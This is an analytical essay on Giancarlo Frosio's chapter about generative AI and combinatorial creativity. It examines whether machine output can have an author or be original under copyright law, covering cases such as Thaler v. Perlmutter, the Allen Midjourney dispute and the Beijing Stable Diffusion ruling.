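# Giancarlo Frosio's "The Artificial Creatives": combinatorial creativity, AI authorship and copyright

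## The chapter, its publication and the legal ideas it uses

"The Artificial Creatives: The Rise of Combinatorial Creativity from DALL-E to ChatGPT" (2024) is a book chapter by Giancarlo Frosio, professor of intellectual property and technology law at Queen's University Belfast. It is about what generative systems, software that trains on many existing works and then produces new text, images or music on request, mean for artists and copyright. "Combinatorial creativity" means making something new by combining existing ideas, styles or elements, which people have always done. It raises a legal problem when a machine does it, because copyright rewards authors, and in most countries an author has to be human. It is therefore unclear whether anyone does or should own a picture that a machine made.

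Frosio came to the question from copyright history. The NEXA Center, a research centre in Turin where he is a faculty associate, lists his 2018 book on copyright and cumulative creativity, his term for culture that people make by imitating and building on earlier works. He taught at Strasbourg from 2016 to 2021, before going to Belfast. He also works on platform liability, which concerns when a website is legally responsible for what its users post. According to Stanford CIS's *Giancarlo Frosio*, he built the World Intermediary Liability Map at Stanford and edited an Oxford handbook on the subject in 2020.

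### Publication history

The chapter's title changed before publication. In an undated curriculum vitae, *Giancarlo Frosio*, where the latest talk is from November 2022, Frosio lists the chapter as forthcoming in 2023 with the subtitle "the Rise of Combinatorial Creativity from Dall-E to GPT-3". He dated the text 7 February 2023, posted it two days later on SSRN, a website where academics share papers, and last revised it there on 27 December 2024. That version, *The Artificial Creatives* (2023), now has "ChatGPT" in its title. Edward Elgar published the chapter in 2024 as chapter 12, pages 225 to 249, of the *Handbook of Artificial Intelligence at Work*, edited by Martha Garcia-Murillo, Ian MacInnes and Andrea Renda. The publisher's page for the book still lists the chapter under the GPT-3 title.

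Frosio's chapter appears in a handbook about jobs, between a chapter on private-market finance and one on judges and lawyers. Other chapters cover farming, factories, construction and home care. Because of this focus, Frosio had to begin with the people who make creative works for a living, whereas copyright scholars usually begin with the work and ask who owns it.

OpenAI made all three systems named in the two titles. GPT-3 (2020) was a language model, software that can write whole pages by repeatedly predicting how a text will continue. *The Guardian* ran an article written with it that September, which *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) cites. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, let people use a later model of the same family through a chat window. DALL-E made pictures from typed descriptions. OpenAI revealed it in 2021 and let the public try it in mid-2022, according to ITdaily's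 *OpenAI retires AI image model DALL-E*. All of this is now old technology. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* set 12 May 2026 as the shutdown date for developers using DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* gave the date for the version inside ChatGPT, where a newer image system had already taken over. In music, *The Authorship Distraction* (2025) points out that a generator with enough computing power can finish a professional piece in less time than it takes to play it.

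The law in the chapter goes out of date more slowly than the software. A court deciding who is the author of a work looks at what a person contributed, and that test stays the same when software produces sharper pictures or catchier tunes. Speed and price matter more for the question of incentives, since there is little reason to subsidise a song that costs almost nothing to make.

### What Frosio sets out to do

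In the abstract, Frosio sets out to examine how systems such as DALL-E, ChatGPT and Jasper (a commercial writing tool) affect artists and other creatives "as a category of workers". He places "great emphasis" on the machine as an author and the consequences for copyright law. He also considers incentives for AI-generated output, that is, whether lawmakers should reward somebody for it, and promises suggestions for limiting the disruption to the creative market.

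The main legal ideas are authorship and incentives, which are easy to confuse. Whether a machine can be an author is a question about current law, while whether anyone should be rewarded for its output is a question about what the law should be. A lawyer can consistently hold that the machine is not an author and that parliament should create a new right for the company that runs it. Another might find that existing law does extend to machine output and think this is a mistake that parliament should correct.

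Frosio does not give his answers in the abstract. On incentives, he writes only that introducing them is "a critical policy decision" with consequences for human creations and creatives. But he had already answered both questions at length in a study that anyone can download.

### The 2020 study

That study, "Copyright – Is the machine an author?", is the fifth chapter of *Artificial intelligence in the audiovisual sector*, by Burri, Eskens and colleagues. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body in Strasbourg, published the volume in December 2020. It followed a workshop the Observatory had organised a year earlier, where Frosio spoke on copyright in AI-generated audiovisual works.

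Frosio begins with the technology and then takes up legal personality, authorship and originality as conditions for protection. He then lists possible policies, from leaving machine output free for everyone to creating a right for whoever publishes it. He excludes from the 2020 study whether a developer infringes copyright by training a system on other people's works, and whether the output can itself infringe. Both questions matter a great deal to working artists, probably more than whether a machine can be an author.

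The later abstract repeats much of this study, in places almost word for word. In 2020 Frosio opened by saying that intelligent machines come "to serve diverse purposes, replacing humans potentially everywhere", and added that AI might take over even activities that are "more inherently human". In 2023 he wrote that the technology "serves diverse purposes and could possibly replace humans everywhere", and called creativity a field that was "once inherently human-centered".

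Both the 2020 study and the chapter's abstract contain the phrase "incentives to bolster innovation and commercialisation". In the 2020 study, Frosio then called the need for such incentives "questionable" because of the effect they could have on human creations. The abstract still mentions that effect but omits the word "questionable". The omission may not be significant, since authors often use an abstract to raise a question that the text answers later, but it means the 2020 conclusions can't automatically be quoted as the chapter's.

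The study came out in December 2020, before OpenAI unveiled DALL-E. The technology Frosio treats as the breakthrough is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which the researcher Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks that compete. One produces images, and the other tries to tell them apart from the real images in a training set. The first improves using the second's feedback, until it can produce new images with the same statistical properties as the originals. Frosio's main example is the "Portrait of Edmond de Belamy", which the Paris art collective Obvious made with a GAN and Christie's sold for $432,500.

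To make a picture like that, people had to gather the training images, run the system and pick a result worth framing. Someone using DALL-E did none of the training and might have typed a single sentence. When Frosio writes in 2020 about the people who train and instruct a machine, he has in mind a smaller group who did more of the work than the members of the public who began using these systems two years later. His remarks can't be applied to a one-line prompt without some care.

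In 2020, Frosio noted that most creatives did not yet fear that robots would replace them. Francisco Javier Cabrera Blázquez, a legal analyst at the Observatory who wrote the volume's introductory texts, thought fears for creative jobs "most probably unwarranted, at least for the time being". Little more than two years later, Frosio was promising ways to reduce the harm to creatives. Concern for artists as workers is therefore the newest part of the project, while he had been making the arguments about authorship and incentives for years. His curriculum vitae lists several other pieces on the same subject, including "Four Theories in Search of an A(I)uthor" (2022).

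### The legal terms

Copyright gives the author of a work exclusive rights over it for a limited time. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Copyright* explains that other people need permission to copy or publish the work, and that they can also infringe by competing with something substantially similar. Copyright protects expression but not ideas, so anyone may write a novel about a whale hunt, but they may not copy another living novelist's chapters. A common justification is that exclusive rights encourage people to create. Under incentive theory, a stricter version of this argument, copyright is justified only to the extent that it leads to works that nobody would otherwise make or distribute.

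To illustrate the other terms, suppose a café owner types "a slow bossa nova about rain" into a music generator and gets a finished song a minute later.

Whether copyright can protect the song depends largely on how much of it the café owner made. If she wrote the words, threw out the melody twice and rearranged the second verse, the song is AI-assisted output, meaning a person made original creative choices while using an AI tool. Copyright can cover what she contributed, much as it covers a photograph someone took with a camera. If she typed one line and kept whatever came back, the song is AI-generated output, because the system determined the expression and no person made a sufficient creative choice. Frosio drew the same line in the 2020 study, but called the two categories computer-assisted and computer-generated creativity. Many real cases fall between the two, such as when someone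 tries two hundred prompts and feels like the author, though a court may disagree.

The company that built the generator does not own the song by default either. It can hold copyright in its software, but as Frosio pointed out in 2020, that protection does not extend to what the software produces. Likewise, the maker of a word processor does not own the letters people write with it.

In copyright law, originality means the required link between author and work, rather than novelty, as in ordinary speech. The formula in EU law is "the author's own intellectual creation". Hard work does not supply that link. Someone may spend months putting a town's telephone numbers in alphabetical order and produce nothing original, because alphabetical order leaves no choices to make. Similarly, the café song could be unlike anything anyone has heard before and still not be original if it contains no person's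 choices.

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Human beings and companies have it, which is why a film studio can own a copyright and sue over it. A music generator does not, so it cannot own the song it produces or sue over it. People who want to give machines rights often compare them to companies. Frosio replied in 2020 that a company's copyright goes back to a work that a human being created, even though ownership can later pass to the company. Making the generator a legal person would give the song a possible owner, but it would not settle whether the song had an author.

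If the song has no author and no originality, it most likely falls into the public domain, where anyone may use it because no exclusive right covers it. The bar next door could then play the café's song every evening without paying anyone. The public domain includes both old works whose copyright has run out and things that never had copyright. In 2020 Frosio thought this was the most likely result under existing law for output in which no person had made an original contribution.

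Lawmakers who dislike that result could create a related right without rewriting the rules on authorship. A related right is narrower than copyright, exists alongside it, and often has no originality test. Record producers have one in many countries. When a band records a song, the songwriter holds the copyright in the song, and the producer holds a separate right in the recording in return for the trouble and expense of making it. The producer does not have to prove creativity. The United States is an exception and protects recordings through copyright itself. A related right could cover the café song without treating the generator as having a personality to express. In the 2020 study Frosio also calls this a "neighbouring right", and he uses the Latin term *sui generis*, "of its own kind", for a right that lawmakers design for one special purpose.

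## From cumulative creativity to combination by machines

Before Frosio wrote about machines, he spent years arguing that people have always made culture by copying each other. He makes the case at greatest length in *Reconciling copyright with cumulative creativity* (2018), a history from cave art to digital remix. If he is right, it is hard to dismiss a machine's output merely because it recombines other people's work, though that doesn't mean the machine is doing the same thing as people.

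### The three paradigms

Frosio divides this history into three paradigms, meaning sets of shared assumptions about how people create and what they may reuse. According to the *Book Review* on the intellectual property blog IPKat, he calls them Harmony, Separation and Reconciliation.

The period of harmony runs from Homer to Shakespeare. Much of the evidence for it is in an earlier article. *Rediscovering Cumulative Creativity From the Oral Formulaic Tradition to Digital Remix* (Frosio, 2014) stages a mock trial in which Chuck D of the rap group Public Enemy is in court for sampling and dead poets testify for him, starting with Homer. The classicist Milman Parry had noticed that Homer's stock descriptions, such as "swift-footed" Achilles, change with the metre of the line and not with events in the story. Parry concluded that generations of singers had built up a store of ready-made phrases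 that fitted the verse. Each singer performed from that store and added a little to it. Parry thought plagiarism was impossible in such a tradition.

People continued to build on each other's work in writing. In the thirteenth century the monk Bonaventure listed four ways of making a book. A scribe copies, a compiler puts together other people's passages, and a commentator adds explanations to them. Even the fourth, the author, writes other people's words alongside his own.

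Separation begins when people come to see the artist as an individual genius. The IPKat reviewer points to Albrecht Dürer, who in 1511 warned "envious thieves" to keep their hands off his work, though he could not enforce this. Theories of property in ideas followed, and then copyright, which lawmakers extended to more kinds of work and for longer periods. Mimler (2019), in *Giancarlo Frosio, Reconciling Copyright with Cumulative Creativity*, reports that Frosio gives the examples of Tintin, James Bond and Harry Potter, whose creators borrowed heavily from the public domain but whose rights holders now make it hard for fans to borrow from them. Frosio also argues that TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property, has spread this model to communities that used to create cumulatively.

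Frosio both predicts reconciliation and proposes it. He thinks the internet has revived the older way of working through fan fiction, mash-ups and remixes, and that the people who make these mostly don't need payment as an incentive. He wants the law to make room for them alongside individual authors, through a reform based on user rights, access, the public domain and inclusivity. Frosio objects to lawmakers calling the public's freedoms "exceptions" to copyright, so a policy of user rights would presumably treat them as entitlements. Inclusivity is his alternative to exclusivity, which requires anyone who wants to adapt a work to get permission and pay first.

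Mimler praises the book's range of historical and anthropological sources and finds the reform chapter compelling, and the IPKat writer nominated it for the blog's book of the year. Neither reviewer really argues with it, though the IPKat writer notes in brackets that the history is "mostly western". Frosio brings in *Gilgamesh* and the *Mahabharata* in the 2014 article, but a claim about how humans in general create needs more non-Western examples than a claim about European literature would.

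### Would Virgil have infringed copyright?

Roman literature is a good place to test the argument, because scholars have sorted its borrowing into grades. In the 2014 article Frosio describes three:

- *Interpretatio* is direct translation. Cicero called Ennius's *Medea* a word-for-word version of the play by Euripides.
- *Imitatio* is adaptation, in which a writer borrows the form or the content, or both, from one or more well-known Greek works.
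- *Aemulatio* is creative rivalry, as when Virgil set out to match Homer's epics, or Horace the lyrics of Alcaeus.

Romans did not think this shameful. Seneca the Elder described it as open borrowing that readers were meant to notice. According to Mimler, Frosio claims in the book that modern copyright would prohibit even *aemulatio*, the loosest of the three.

That seems too broad. Translating a living author's play without permission plainly infringes copyright today. But copyright doesn't protect ideas, so anyone may rival Homer by writing an epic about a survivor of Troy who wanders the sea. Virgil also translated some of Homer's lines almost word for word, and Macrobius quoted them in the fifth century AD as he went through the *Aeneid* book by book. Those lines would be the copyright problem, whatever one calls the poem as a whole.

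Even then, Homer's heirs would have no claim, because copyright in Europe now generally lasts for seventy years after the author's death, and Homer, if he existed, died centuries before Virgil. But Macrobius's list also includes the Romans Lucretius and Catullus, who both died in the 50s BC, only a few decades before Virgil wrote the *Aeneid*. Their heirs could have sued, and the result would have depended on how much he took. So Frosio is right that a modern Virgil would need a lawyer, though for copying lines rather than for competing with earlier poets.

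The grades are also less distinct than a list suggests. Tutrone (2019) quotes the Latinist Gian Biagio Conte, who thinks *imitatio* and *aemulatio* "tend to converge" in much classical poetry. Kaffash (2026), in *From Imitation to Plagiarism*, argues that Greeks and Romans treated imitation as the core of a literary education but still objected when someone improperly used another writer's expression or style. This is a bit like the modern distinction between ideas and expression, and it suggests that the title "Harmony" overstates how accepting the period was of copying.

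### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The word "combinatorial" in the title of Frosio's chapter recalls the work of Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist who defined creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. She distinguished three kinds, which *The Use of Copyrighted Works by AI Systems* (Degli Esposti, Lagioia and Sartor, 2019) applied to machines. Combinational creativity combines familiar ideas, as in an armchair shaped like an avocado. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing set of rules, as when a composer writes another fugue in Bach's manner. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, as when composers gave up musical keys.

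Frosio's title can naturally be read as connecting the 2018 book to Boden's classification, but this is an inference. His abstract mentions neither Boden nor cumulative creativity, and it does not define "combinatorial". The spelling doesn't show whether he relies on Boden, since Degli Esposti and colleagues also write "combinatorial" when they paraphrase her.

If Frosio did mean Boden's term, it describes only part of what generative systems do. For The Next Rembrandt, Microsoft and the Rembrandt House Museum trained a system on all of Rembrandt's portraits and had it produce a new one. That is exploration, because the system worked within one painter's rules. Other researchers have tried to make machines break such rules. Degli Esposti and colleagues describe CAN, a variant of the GAN in which a sketch scores well if it looks like art but does not fit any style the judging network has learned,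 such as Impressionism. One can doubt that this is transformation in Boden's sense, since the researchers decided in advance to reward departures from known styles.

The full headline of The Conversation's *AI can replicate human creativity in two key ways* (2023) says that AI "falls apart" when asked for something truly new. This judgement was about the systems of June 2023 and can't safely be applied to the much stronger ones people use now.

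### How a trained model makes a new combination

OpenAI used the avocado armchair as one of its examples when it introduced DALL-E. Later image systems such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion would produce it roughly as follows.

Developers collect a huge number of captioned pictures. They add random noise to a picture and have a neural network estimate that noise, using the caption as a clue. When the estimate is wrong, the training software slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its calculations. After many repetitions, the parameters reflect regularities across the pictures, such as the usual proportions of an armchair or the texture of avocado skin.

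To make a new picture, the system converts the user's words into numbers and starts from pure noise. The network estimates which part of the image is noise, the system removes some of it, and the cycle repeats. The words guide every round, so if the user asks for an avocado armchair, what the network learned about armchairs and about avocados affects the same patch of the image. The training set doesn't need to have included a picture of an avocado armchair. The same request produces a different chair if the starting noise is different.

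Stable Diffusion has no library of pictures to cut from, so its output isn't a collage. Its developers trained it on more than two billion pictures, and the finished model took up about four gigabytes. That is about two bytes per picture, enough to hold two letters of the alphabet. Craig (2025), in *The AI-Copyright Trap*, describes training as turning a work's meaning "into math".

Some older programs worked by joining pieces. Degli Esposti and colleagues contrast WASP, a Spanish poetry program that combined separate elements according to rules, with Microsoft's Xiaoice, which learned from 2,027 modern Chinese poems and then generated more than 12 million. They write that with learned systems, one can no longer pick out the fragments that came from earlier works.

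Image models usually learn patterns from their training pictures, but they can also memorise individual pictures, especially ones that occur many times in the training set. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 images from the caption of each. Among the resulting 175 million images, they found only about a hundred near-exact copies of training pictures, even though they were looking where copying was most likely.

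### Measuring how new the output is

In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Ximing Lu and colleagues measured how much of a passage could be assembled from existing phrases. They searched a very large collection of web text for exact or near matches to stretches of words in passages by professional writers and by language models. A passage scores higher on their "creativity index" when fewer of its words fall inside such matches. The professionals' index was on average 66.2% higher than the models'. Alignment, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and behave acceptably, lowered the models' index by 30.1% on average.

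So these models relied on existing wording more than professionals did, but some of the gap came from how companies refined the models after training them on other people's text, rather than from that training itself. The models were from the GPT-4 generation, and newer ones could score differently. The index also measures wording rather than ideas. A Homeric singer who worked from stock phrases would score poorly, which is a reason not to treat the index as a measure of creativity in Frosio's sense.

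An older and much larger study of pictures, Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art* (2024), examined over 4 million artworks by more than 50,000 users of an online art platform. Artists who adopted image generators produced 25% more work, and over time viewers became 50% more likely to mark their work as a favourite. The most novel subjects these artists tried became more novel, while their average subject became less so. Their visual style became less novel, both at its most novel and on average. Image generators seem to help some people reach unusual combinations while most of the output becomes more alike.

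### Is it creativity in the same sense?

The case for continuity is stronger than people who call AI output "mere remix" tend to allow. Parry wrote that the oral poet's whole art was "to make a poem like the poems he has heard", which very nearly describes a language model. Degli Esposti and colleagues point out that human works also depend on earlier works, as well as on the author's experience and skill. Pilati and Tartari (2025) give a history much like Frosio's, in which AI follows oral tradition and the individualism of the industrial age. Borrowing can't be what disqualifies DALL-E, since it did not disqualify Homer.

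In the 2014 article, Frosio extends the comparison only to human remixers working with digital media, treating the sample as the modern counterpart of the singer's formula. In the chapter's abstract, he mentions "AI-generated creativity" without saying whether it is the same creativity that singers and remixers have, so extending the comparison from Homer to machines is an inference from his history.

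There are reasons to hesitate before extending the argument for cumulative creativity to machines. The poets Seneca describes borrowed from writers they admired and wanted readers to notice. A generator doesn't borrow out of admiration, and it usually can't credit its sources because its parameters keep no record of which works shaped a given output. Frosio also wrote the 2018 book to defend fans and remixers against companies that control culture. Using it to defend a company that trains on other people's work and sells the results would be odd, though not contradictory.

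Langland-Hassan's *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence* collects several further doubts that philosophers have. The creativity may belong to the developer, or creativity may require consciousness or agency, which a model may lack. These doubts depend partly on facts about the machine, so they might not apply to a different machine.

In *The Death of the AI Author*, Craig and Kerr (2021) argue that AI authorship is a category mistake, because authorship is a form of communication between people whose purpose is to develop a self and relationships with others. Better output therefore brings a machine no closer to being an author. Craig later applied the same reasoning to training, arguing that a machine does not read or enjoy the novels it is trained on, because it is not an audience that anyone could address.

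Craig and Kerr are awkward opponents for the continuity case because they reject the Romantic genius, just as Frosio does. They argue that people who credit a machine with authorship rely on the Romantic picture, because they imagine a lone mind that produces works. Without that picture, authorship consists of people addressing each other, which the machine was never doing. So in their view, humans and machines are not in the same position merely because no human author creates from nothing. Homer fits this account well. There may have been no single Homer, but a singer stood in front of an audience at every performance.

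The weakness in Craig and Kerr's argument is that it depends largely on their definition of authorship. No experiment could count against that definition, and someone who cares about the poem more than the relationship has little reason to accept it. Boden defines creativity in terms of ideas that are new, surprising and valuable, and an avocado armchair can be all three whoever or whatever drew it. So one can call the output creative in her sense and still agree with Craig and Kerr that it has no author. Frosio's history supports calling it creative, because it shows that borrowing is compatible with creativity. It gives much less support to the idea of a machine author, since all the borrowers in it are human.

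People can also communicate through things they did not write. If the café owner generates ten songs about rain and plays one of them at her mother's birthday, she is telling her mother something by choosing it. Bonaventure might have called her a compiler. Copyright can protect a compiler's work too, but only if the choices are original enough.

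## Whether machine output can have an author and be original

In his 2020 chapter for Burri and colleagues, Frosio considers whether machine output meets three requirements for copyright: a holder with legal personality, an author, and originality. He concludes that the output of a machine working alone meets none of them, and courts have since mostly agreed. Courts disagree about whether a person who types instructions into the machine can be the author of its output, a question Frosio had less reason to consider in 2020.

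### Legal personality

A copyright needs an owner who can hold rights. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia made a robot called Sophia a citizen, which Frosio dismisses as a PR stunt and, following the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, compares to Caligula making his horse a senator. A month later Tokyo gave a chatbot official residence in one of its wards. The same year the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons". It was trying to decide who should pay when a robot injures somebody although nobody built it badly or used it carelessly. In a 2020 draft report on intellectual property, the Parliament considered legal personality for AI inappropriate.

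Frosio relies on two main arguments against machines having legal personality. Pagallo points out that today's machines are not self-conscious, have no human-like intentions and do not suffer. Nadia Banteka studied American cases and found that courts ask whether a statute grants the entity personality, whether it can sue and be sued, and whether it is a group of human beings. Banteka's argument is stronger, because companies aren't self-conscious either, yet they have been legal persons for centuries. Frosio concludes that machines do not have legal personality now and most likely won't for the foreseeable future.

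He is probably right, but this test matters less than its place at the front suggests, because a machine's output could have an owner even if the machine could not own anything. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to claim ownership this way when he applied to the US Copyright Office to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture generated by his "Creativity Machine". He named the machine as the author and, as the legal scholar Danny Friedmann recounts, asked the Office to register the picture as a work made for hire, the American category in which an employer owns what an employee creates. Thaler would have owned the copyright and the machine would have needed no rights, so the dispute was about authorship.

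### Authorship

No treaty defines "author", so Frosio looks for clues about whether an author must be human. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, protection normally lasts for the author's life plus a number of years and can depend on the author's nationality or residence, but a machine has no lifespan or nationality. Spanish law expressly defines the author as a human being, and Australian law requires the author to be a citizen or resident. In *Painer*, an EU case about a portrait photograph, the court's Advocate General wrote that copyright protects "only human creations", including those made with a technical aid such as a camera.

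Frosio cites the European Commission's 1989 proposal for a directive on software. The Commission predicted that people would contribute less and less to programs that machines write, but it still assumed that a human author "in the widest sense" would always be present. That assumption was safe in 1989, but it is much harder to defend when a person contributes only a six-word prompt.

Frosio also notes a practical gap in EU law, which presumes that the person named on a work is its author until someone proves otherwise. Anyone can therefore put their name on a picture made by a machine and be presumed its author until an opponent proves that a machine made it.

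Frosio's best authority for the United States is *Naruto v. Slater*. A macaque in Indonesia took pictures of itself with a wildlife photographer's camera, and an animal rights group sued on the monkey's behalf. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that the monkey could not sue under the Copyright Act, partly because the Act mentions an author's widow, children and grandchildren. Frosio wrote that this reasoning could "easily be extended" to AI.

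In 2025 another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, reasoned in much the same way in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The judges relied on the Act's references to an author's death and heirs, among other provisions, and held that a human must author a work "in the first instance". Copyright terms based on an author's lifespan would have been a weak reason by themselves, since American law gives works made for hire a fixed term, but human employees make those works too. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal and gave no reasons, according to Bomboy (2026) in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, but the Supreme Court has not addressed it.

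The Chinese cases in Frosio's study also fit his view. In *Feilin* (2019), a case about a report that a law firm produced with legal database software, the Beijing Internet Court held that only natural persons can be authors. But the judges thought the software's user should get some kind of protection, which they did not specify, to encourage people to buy the software and spread its output. Later that year, a court in Shenzhen protected a financial article by Dreamwriter, a writing program from the technology company Tencent. Frosio reads this as protection for the people at Tencent who chose the data, the templates and the conditions that triggered an article.

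British law does not fit easily with the broad agreement Frosio describes that authors are human. Long before image generators, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 recognised works that a computer generates without any human author. It treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work as the author.

One way to preserve that agreement is to say that section 9(3) is not really about authorship. Rosati, in *The future of the movie industry in the wake of generative AI*, published in September 2025, thinks it more appropriate to treat the section as a special or related right. Judges have done little to clarify it. In *THJ v. Sheridan* (2023), the Court of Appeal did not need to apply the section because it could identify a human author. It's also unclear who makes the "necessary" arrangements. Friedmann reports Jyh-An Lee's objection that programmers,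 data providers, trainers and operators may all be indispensable. The section was still in force when Rosati wrote, though she cites a forthcoming article by J. Parish titled "Time to repeal section 9(3)".

### Originality

Frosio thinks originality would remain an obstacle even if lawmakers accepted non-human authors, and he bases this on a series of judgments. In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a writer can be original through the choice, sequence and combination of words. In *Painer* (2011), it held that a portrait photographer can leave a "personal touch" by making free and creative choices. In *Football Dataco* (2012), it ruled that labour and skill do not justify copyright if they express no originality. The US Supreme Court had already rejected labour as a basis for copyright in *Feist* (1991), a case about a telephone directory.

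Frosio draws from these the general rule that a work is original if it represents its author's self. A machine has no self, so its output can't be original unless machines become self-conscious. Pamela Samuelson wrote in 1986 that the American standard was so low that a computer's work might meet it. Frosio replies that it doesn't matter how low the standard is, because a machine lacks the right kind of quality and no amount of novelty or skill can make up for that.

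Frosio adds that "author" comes from the Greek *autos*, "self". Dictionaries usually derive it from the Latin *auctor*, from a verb meaning "to increase", but the legal argument does not depend on the etymology.

The rule requiring self-expression is probably too strong, because courts look for a person's choices, which need not express a self. Friedmann describes a Dutch case about Willem Endstra, a property dealer who talked to the police in a car while they recorded him. After his murder, newspapers and other media published the transcripts, and his family tried to stop them. Lower courts ruled that there was no copyright because he had not meant to create anything. In 2008 the Dutch Supreme Court disagreed, holding that copyright does not require a conscious intention to create a work. If someone can create a work without meaning to, the law seems to require less than self-expression.

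The American authorities also keep originality and authorship further apart than Frosio does. The US Copyright Office refused to register Jason Allen's prize-winning AI picture, and Allen sued. In *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Office objects that most of the creativity was not Allen's, and says it never found the picture insufficiently creative. On that view, even a very striking machine-made picture can fail to qualify for copyright because it has no author, so a separate test about the self adds little.

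Frosio mentions that some scholars prefer a test in which a judge looks only at the output and compares it with what already exists, as patent examiners do with inventions. A machine could pass that test, but he presents it as a proposal, and the case law he surveys is against it. He cites Boden's book *The Creative Mind* when he discusses the test, so he knew her work by 2020.

The originality requirement is another problem for section 9(3). A work normally has to be original to get copyright in Britain, and Frosio counts Britain among the countries that now look for the author's personality in the work. It's difficult to see how a picture with no human author could be an author's own intellectual creation. Judges would have to relax the test for such pictures, or the section would protect very little.

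In *Generative AI in Court*, Frosio (2023) again asks whether AI can "be an author and own a copyright", this time as one of several issues before the courts. In the abstract of "The Artificial Creatives", Frosio withdraws none of the 2020 conclusions.

### One prompt, or three hundred

Suppose Ana types "a heron in the rain, woodblock print" into an image generator and keeps the first picture. Ben also wants a heron, but he revises his prompt three hundred times, chooses one picture from the many results, then redraws the wings and repaints the sky by hand. Nobody has ruled on exactly these facts, so some of these answers are predictions.

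| | Ana's picture | Ben's picture before he edits it | Ben's hand edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No copyright | No copyright, in the Copyright Office's view | Copyright, if they are creative enough |
| EU | Very probably no copyright | Depends on how much he controlled | Copyright, if they show free and creative choices |
| United Kingdom | Perhaps a section 9(3) right, with an uncertain owner | As in the EU, with section 9(3) as a possible fallback | As in the EU |
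| China | Probably no copyright | Probably copyright | Copyright, if they are original |

In a January 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that copyright can cover AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expression (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). Modifying or arranging the output can be enough, but merely writing prompts is not. About half of the more than 10,000 comments the Office received dealt with the issue, and the Library of Congress' *Inside the Copyright Office’s Report, Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) reports that the vast majority of commenters thought existing law was adequate and that wholly AI-generated material could not be copyrighted.

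Ben's persistence doesn't help him, because the Office, in a passage the National Law Review quotes, compares revising a prompt to "re-rolling" dice, which gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control. In a similar case, Allen made "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" by entering at least 624 prompts into the image generator Midjourney and then changing the result in Photoshop. The picture won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The Office says he could probably have registered it if he had disclaimed the parts Midjourney made, but he wanted to register all of it. His lawsuit was still undecided on 7 July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared.

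Kristina Kashtanova did somewhat better with a comic, "Zarya of the Dawn". The Office registered her text and her arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual Midjourney images. Ben might therefore get more copyright protection by putting his heron in a picture book than by writing more prompts.

For the EU and Britain, Rosati's test is whether human involvement and control "remain significant throughout". Ana would almost certainly fail it, while Ben could reasonably argue that he passes. A court would have to decide, picture by picture, how many of his three hundred revisions count as free and creative choices.

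Ben has a useful precedent in China. In February 2023 Li Yunkai used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, with about 20 prompts for what he wanted and about 120 for what he didn't want. He posted it online as "Spring Breeze Brings Tenderness". A blogger removed his watermark and used the picture to illustrate a post. That November the Beijing Internet Court ruled that the picture was Li's work because he had made enough choices in selecting and ordering prompts, setting parameters and picking the result. It awarded him 500 yuan, about $70, and an apology.

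Li also persuaded the court that the same prompt would produce the same picture again. That can be true of Stable Diffusion if the user fixes the "seed", the number that determines the starting noise. Friedmann doubts that Li's demonstration proved this, since a video of someone making a picture once doesn't show that the process is repeatable.

The ruling supports Frosio's view that the machine is not the author, because the judges treated Stable Diffusion as a tool and Li as the creator. But it conflicts with his expectation that courts would filter out whatever came from the machine's choices and protect only what the person had added, which is roughly what the US Copyright Office does. The Beijing judges gave Li copyright in the whole picture, although he had drawn none of it.

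### Do painters and photographers have it easier?

Friedmann thinks the American and Chinese authorities make the same mistake but reach opposite results. Both ask whether the user had the finished picture in mind and controlled how it was made. He calls this a "platonic" standard and argues that artists in other media often don't meet it.

Friedmann gives examples of artists who left part of their work to chance or to other people. Thomas Mangelsen photographed bears in Alaska for a week and learned only weeks later, when the film was processed, that he had photographed a salmon leaping into a bear's mouth. Jackson Pollock dripped and poured paint. Rubens had pupils who painted in his style, and Jeff Koons has employees make his works from detailed instructions. Napoleon Sarony, whose portrait of Oscar Wilde led the US Supreme Court to accept photographs as copyright works in 1884, seems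 to have had an assistant take the picture. Friedmann compares the user of a generator to a witness who corrects a police sketch. He argues that if the corrections become detailed enough, they stop being ideas and become expression.

He does not want Ben to have a copyright, though. He would openly favour human authors by applying a different standard to AI-assisted work, and he objects to the Office pretending that it treats everyone alike.

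The Office has a good answer on chance. It says in its brief that randomness doesn't rule out copyright but does show how much of a picture came from Midjourney. One user asked for a white bunny with low ears and got several with high ears and one with an ear missing. Another asked for a "celadon owl pitcher", a pale green jug in the shape of an owl, and got twelve quite different jugs from the same words. As the Office pointed out in its 2025 report, Pollock chose the colours and the number of layers and placed the paint with his own body. He couldn't predict every splash, but nobody else decided where the paint went.

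Koons is a poor example for Friedmann as well. Koons owns what his employees make largely because American law gives employers the copyright in their employees' work, and those employees, unlike a generator, are human authors.

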